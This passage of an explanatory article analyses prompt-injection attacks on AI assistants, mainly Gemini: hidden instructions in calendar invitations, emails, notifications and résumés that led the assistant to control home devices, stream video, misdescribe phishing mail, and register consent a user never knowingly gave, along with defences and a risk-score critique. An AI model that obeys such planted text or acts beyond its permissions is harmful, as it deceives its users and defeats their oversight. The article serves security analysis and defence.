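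Job applications offer better evidence that ordinary people can try prompt injection. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 200,000 real résumés and found hidden injections in roughly 1%, a share that had risen noticeably over the previous one to two years. But more than 90% of the injected texts contained no explicit instructions, so most were far from behaving like malware. Companies have used prompt injection too. Alibaba's cloud business had sent agents prompts that sought data from users' machines as an anti-abuse measure, and said in December that it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

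Criminals are now preparing attacks much closer to those in the Gemini paper. Proofpoint found tools for sale on underground forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, web pages and calendar invitations containing injections. A buyer needs less skill than the computing graduate in the TARA. In one example, the invitation appeared in the victim's Outlook calendar before they had accepted it, and its text was meant to make an assistant upload data to the attacker. Outlook is a Microsoft product, so this doesn't settle the argument about Google's defaults, but it shows that criminals are also trying to use calendar invitations. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and said that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation rather than observed attacks.

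Three months later, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that carried hidden instructions for AI assistants. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) explains that each email also had a conventional lure for the human reader, a password-protected attachment. The hidden text was meant to make an assistant summarize the email as legitimate or urgent. Like Yair's fake WhatsApp message, this technique exploits the user's trust in the assistant and needs no tool beyond the ability to read mail. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant followed the instructions.

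## What Yair asks of AI vendors

Nassi and colleagues wanted vendors to act before criminals took up such attacks. They hoped for a "wake-up call" like the Jeep Cherokee attack, and were looking ahead to LLMs in self-driving cars and humanoid robots, where a hijacked model could injure someone. Nassi told Wired that companies were adding LLMs to applications faster than they were adding security. The Jeep comparison also suggests how slowly an industry can respond. The researchers partly credit the change in opinion about cars to two academic papers published in 2010 and 2011.

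### The defences proposed in 2025

The paper puts most of the burden on vendors. Besides doubting that users can manage permissions well, Nassi and colleagues argue that good security should make a function safe to use, not switch it off. They base their forecast of the residual risk (the risk that remains once defences are in place) on five measures:

| Defence | What the assistant would do | Attacks it is meant to stop |
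|---|---|---|
| Context isolation | Keep each agent's context from the other agents, and pass only its output to the orchestrator | Automatic agent and app invocation |
| Limits on chained tools | Stop agents from starting one another, and ask the user before an agent uses a second tool in one run | All five classes |
| Input and output checks | Apply fixed rules that look for offensive language and for attempts to call an agent | Short-term context poisoning; automatic agent and app invocation |
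| Control flow integrity | Ask the user to confirm any action that involves outside data | Long-term memory poisoning; automatic agent and app invocation |
| A/B testing | Compare the outcome with and without the outside data, and ask the user to confirm if the two differ | All classes except tool misuse |

They also recommend a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, a notice after every action, and a way to undo it, such as a button that closes the windows again. Undoing helps with windows and deleted events, but not with a stolen email or a video a stranger has already watched.

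Some of the five measures would have done little against the window attack. Gemini already isolated its agents from one another, yet the hostile title still reached the orchestrator. The limit on chained tools applies to a single run of the model, but the window attack took effect on a later turn. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from control flow integrity and A/B testing.

In one passage, the paper says that both of these make the assistant ask the user for confirmation, and in another that they make it refuse the action outright. The difference matters because confirmation leaves part of the burden on the user. Nassi and colleagues leave the countdown out of their forecast for that reason, but they keep the measures that rely on confirmation. A/B testing also has a drawback they don't discuss, which is that the assistant would have to work out many of its answers twice.

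### Two reports to Google

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025 through Google's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. They also asked a few Google employees to escalate the matter. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defences, and the two sides met online on 6 March. Google provided its statement for the paper on 26 June.

By then Google had also published an account of its layered defences. Classifiers, models trained to sort text, look for hostile instructions, and other software removes suspicious links. Wen told Wired that Google's models look for signs of injection when a prompt comes in, while the LLM reasons, and in the answer itself. Gemini also asks for confirmation before sensitive actions. In Google's example, a user asks it to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists them and checks before deleting them. When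 a defence stops an attack, the user sees a security notice with a link to a help page.

This overlaps with the paper's proposals mainly on confirmation. Google notifies users about attacks that failed, while the researchers also wanted notices of every action that went through, which would help when an attack succeeds. According to Nassi and colleagues, Google's layers were either missing or ineffective at the time of their experiments. Google says it verified the improved versions by rerunning the researchers' prompts and many variations of them. That is a sensible way to check whether a known attack still works, but it tests less well how the defences would handle a new one.

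Yair reported a new attack, the notification attack, to Google on 17 August 2025, 52 days after the June statement. Google treated the report as a high priority. According to Yair's SafeBreach post, Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. Yair does not mention a retest of his own in the post.

Google made the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. The Hacker News (2026) notes that SafeBreach lists no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws) for the issue. Companies that track flaws through the catalogue would not have learned of this one there. SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026, more than six months after the fix. It said it aimed to raise awareness and encourage stronger defences, according to SecurityWeek.

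### How the forecast fared

Nassi and colleagues predicted that their five defences would make every class of attack "unlikely". With the defences in place, the average of the six factors from their original risk scores becomes

$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

The low numbers are based on the assumption that an attacker would now need a cluster of GPUs (1), advanced AI skills (1), detailed knowledge of how the vendor built its guardrails (0), and several months (0). Under that assumption, six of the fourteen scenarios fall to medium risk, including the window attack, the video streaming and the worm. Four fall to low and four to very low.

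The forecast has little margin. The paper scores every class at 1.17, and "unlikely" ends at 1.2, so one extra point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and put all six medium risks back at high. The score is also the same however many of the defences apply. Tool misuse, which only the limit on chained tools addresses, scores the same as automatic app invocation, which all five measures address.

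Yair's second project offers a partial test. Working only from Gemini's visible responses, he got past Google's deployed defences by making the assistant register consent that the user had not knowingly given. He regained control of the windows, boiler and lights, and again made a phone stream video over Zoom. (For the Zoom demonstration he used a local server in place of a live website, so that part did not run entirely under real conditions.)

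The paper's own scale shows how far this departs from the forecast. Suppose Yair counts as an expert (1) who needed more than a month (0). His attack required ordinary equipment (3) and a way to message the victim (2), could happen at any time (3), and began with a common request (2). The average is

$$\frac{3+1+3+2+0+2}{6} \approx 1.83$$

which is "likely", and for an attack with critical impact the risk is very high. Scoring user interaction as 1, because the victim must also answer a question, gives 1.67 and a high risk. Either figure is well above 1.17, even with cautious scores for expertise and time.

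The result doesn't refute the forecast, because Google had not deployed the paper's exact defences. In its statements, Google doesn't mention comparing runs with and without outside data, and its confirmation system still allowed a sensitive action after Gemini had read a stranger's text. The strict version of control flow integrity, which refuses such actions, would probably have stopped the attack on the windows. But the result does undermine the forecast's assumptions about attackers. The paper argues against the belief that attacks on LLM products require GPU clusters and inside knowledge, yet its prediction of how well the defences would work rests on much the same belief.

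Google's changes had some effect. When Yair first tried the technique from 2025, Gemini refused every time. He writes that he recovered "almost all" of the earlier harms, but his list omits the theft of meeting titles and email subjects. That may be because, as he also found, Gemini would no longer open web addresses with extra data attached. He gives no success rate for the new attack, so its reliability is unclear.

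### Yair's demands in 2026

Yair concludes in his SafeBreach post that vendors must "move beyond localized mitigations", and he has three changes in mind.

Yair wants vendors to track every channel through which an assistant communicates with its user, including output that the user doesn't notice. This follows from his result, because asking for confirmation protects people only if they know what they are confirming, and a voice assistant can easily show one thing and say another. This looks like the easiest of his demands to meet. Yair doesn't propose a mechanism, but a vendor could, for example, have ordinary software ask for consent in fixed wording, aloud and on the screen, so that the LLM couldn't affect how the question was presented.

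Yair's more fundamental objection is to the architecture. He argues that as long as the LLM is a single "magic box" that takes in backend and frontend instructions together, an attacker only needs to appear legitimate enough to get past the guardrails. He doesn't say whether the replacement should be a second model, a set of rules in conventional code, or a new kind of LLM, though these differ enormously in cost. He also doesn't say which features users would have to give up, or how an outsider could tell that a vendor had done enough.

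The "magic box" complaint is also slightly inaccurate. Separating the system's instructions from the user's would not be enough, because the hostile text in these attacks came from neither the system nor the user. Yair described the problem more accurately when he told the news site Dark Reading that vendors must treat all external input as untrusted "because all external input is a potential instruction" (quoted in Jungco, 2026, *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*).

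Finally, Yair asks vendors to consider users' trust in other people, which his forged message from a manager exploits. Conventional software could partly address this by announcing each sender's name and reading each message word for word, but people also want summaries, and an LLM that summarises ten messages can misattribute any of them.

The case ended with Google improving a classifier in response to the second report, which is the kind of localised fix that Yair considers inadequate. If the fix has held, patching was enough for this attack. The sequence of events supports his view better, because Google strengthened Gemini against one set of attacks and, within two months of its statement, a researcher had reported another way to produce most of the same results. Still, two rounds against one product, with the same researcher involved in both, are limited evidence for judging a whole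 approach.

### Patching or redesign

Wen conceded to Wired that prompt injection would be around for some time, but he hoped Google's layers of defense could get it to a point where "the everyday user doesn't really worry about it that much". Schneier considers it a fundamental property of current LLMs, with an infinite number of possible attacks and "no way to block them as a class". He thinks solving it will take new basic science.

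Wen and Schneier disagree less than it sounds, because Wen is talking about how often people are harmed and Schneier about whether anyone can remove the flaw. Email spam is a fair comparison for Wen's hope, since filters never eliminated it but most people stopped worrying about it. The comparison weakens as assistants gain tools, because an injection that gets past a filter might open a window in someone's home, which is more serious than an unwanted email.

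Few of those involved, including Google, now promise to eliminate prompt injection. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in December 2025 that it may never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection. CyberScoop noted that some AI companies had said much the same. The practical disagreement is over how much an assistant should be allowed to do in the meantime.

The best evidence for adding layers is the browser test of Claude Opus 5, in which no attack got past Anthropic's extra software. But Yair's research shows why a system that resists one set of attacks may not resist the next. David C is wary of filters for known hostile phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he advises buyers to distrust any product said to "stop" prompt injection. He is more positive about methods that only claim to reduce it, such as marking which parts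 of a prompt are data.

He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine their attempts. Yair's own project met a run of refusals before its first success. An attacker who practises on a personal Gemini account leaves the same record of failures on Google's servers, so Google is better placed than any of its users to notice.

David C nevertheless puts design ahead of detection. He advises constraining what the system can do with deterministic safeguards, meaning conventional code that behaves the same way however persuasive the text is. This answers part of Schneier's objection. Nobody can list every hostile prompt, but code that disables the Google Home agent in any conversation containing a stranger's text would stop all of them from controlling the windows.

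In one simple version of this idea, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, an LLM that processes information from someone should have its privileges reduced to that person's level. Suppose a guest emails their arrival time, and the host asks an assistant to read the email and heat the water for then. The guest has no right to control the host's boiler, so an assistant that had read the email wouldn't either, and the host would have to set the boiler by hand. The Record reported that the idea's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

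More elaborate designs are meant to keep some of that usefulness. David C calls a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. In their system, CaMeL, one LLM plans the task from the user's request alone, and another, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data. For the host's request, the plan would be to find the arrival time and then schedule the boiler. A hostile email could supply the wrong time, but it couldn't add a step that opened the window.

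The design works poorly for requests that can't be planned in advance. If the host asks the assistant to do whatever the guest's email requires, the plan depends on the email, so either the separation breaks down or the assistant has to refuse. The design also does little about Yair's forged messages. A model with no tools can still return a false sentence, and if the plan is to read the result aloud, the user will hear it. Redesign would therefore probably help more against the attacks on homes and phones than against those that exploit trust in a manager or a friend.

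David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern as SQL injection if companies build LLMs into most of their applications before designing for it. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches led to better defaults. He suggests that an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection.

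Government advice in 2026 has moved in this direction. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They also warn against checking permissions only once, when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. The NCSC added in May that an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

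In August, after several incidents of AI models taking unsanctioned or unintended actions, the NCSC issued interim advice while it worked on formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommends sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment), human oversight and tightly controlled access. Yair's result is a reason for caution about human oversight, because a person who unknowingly approves an action isn't overseeing it.

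All this advice is for organisations, which can appoint someone to review an agent's permissions and watch its logs. A household that connects Gemini to its boiler has nobody in that role. The household can switch features off, but it depends on Google's design for how Gemini handles a stranger's text and what counts as consent.
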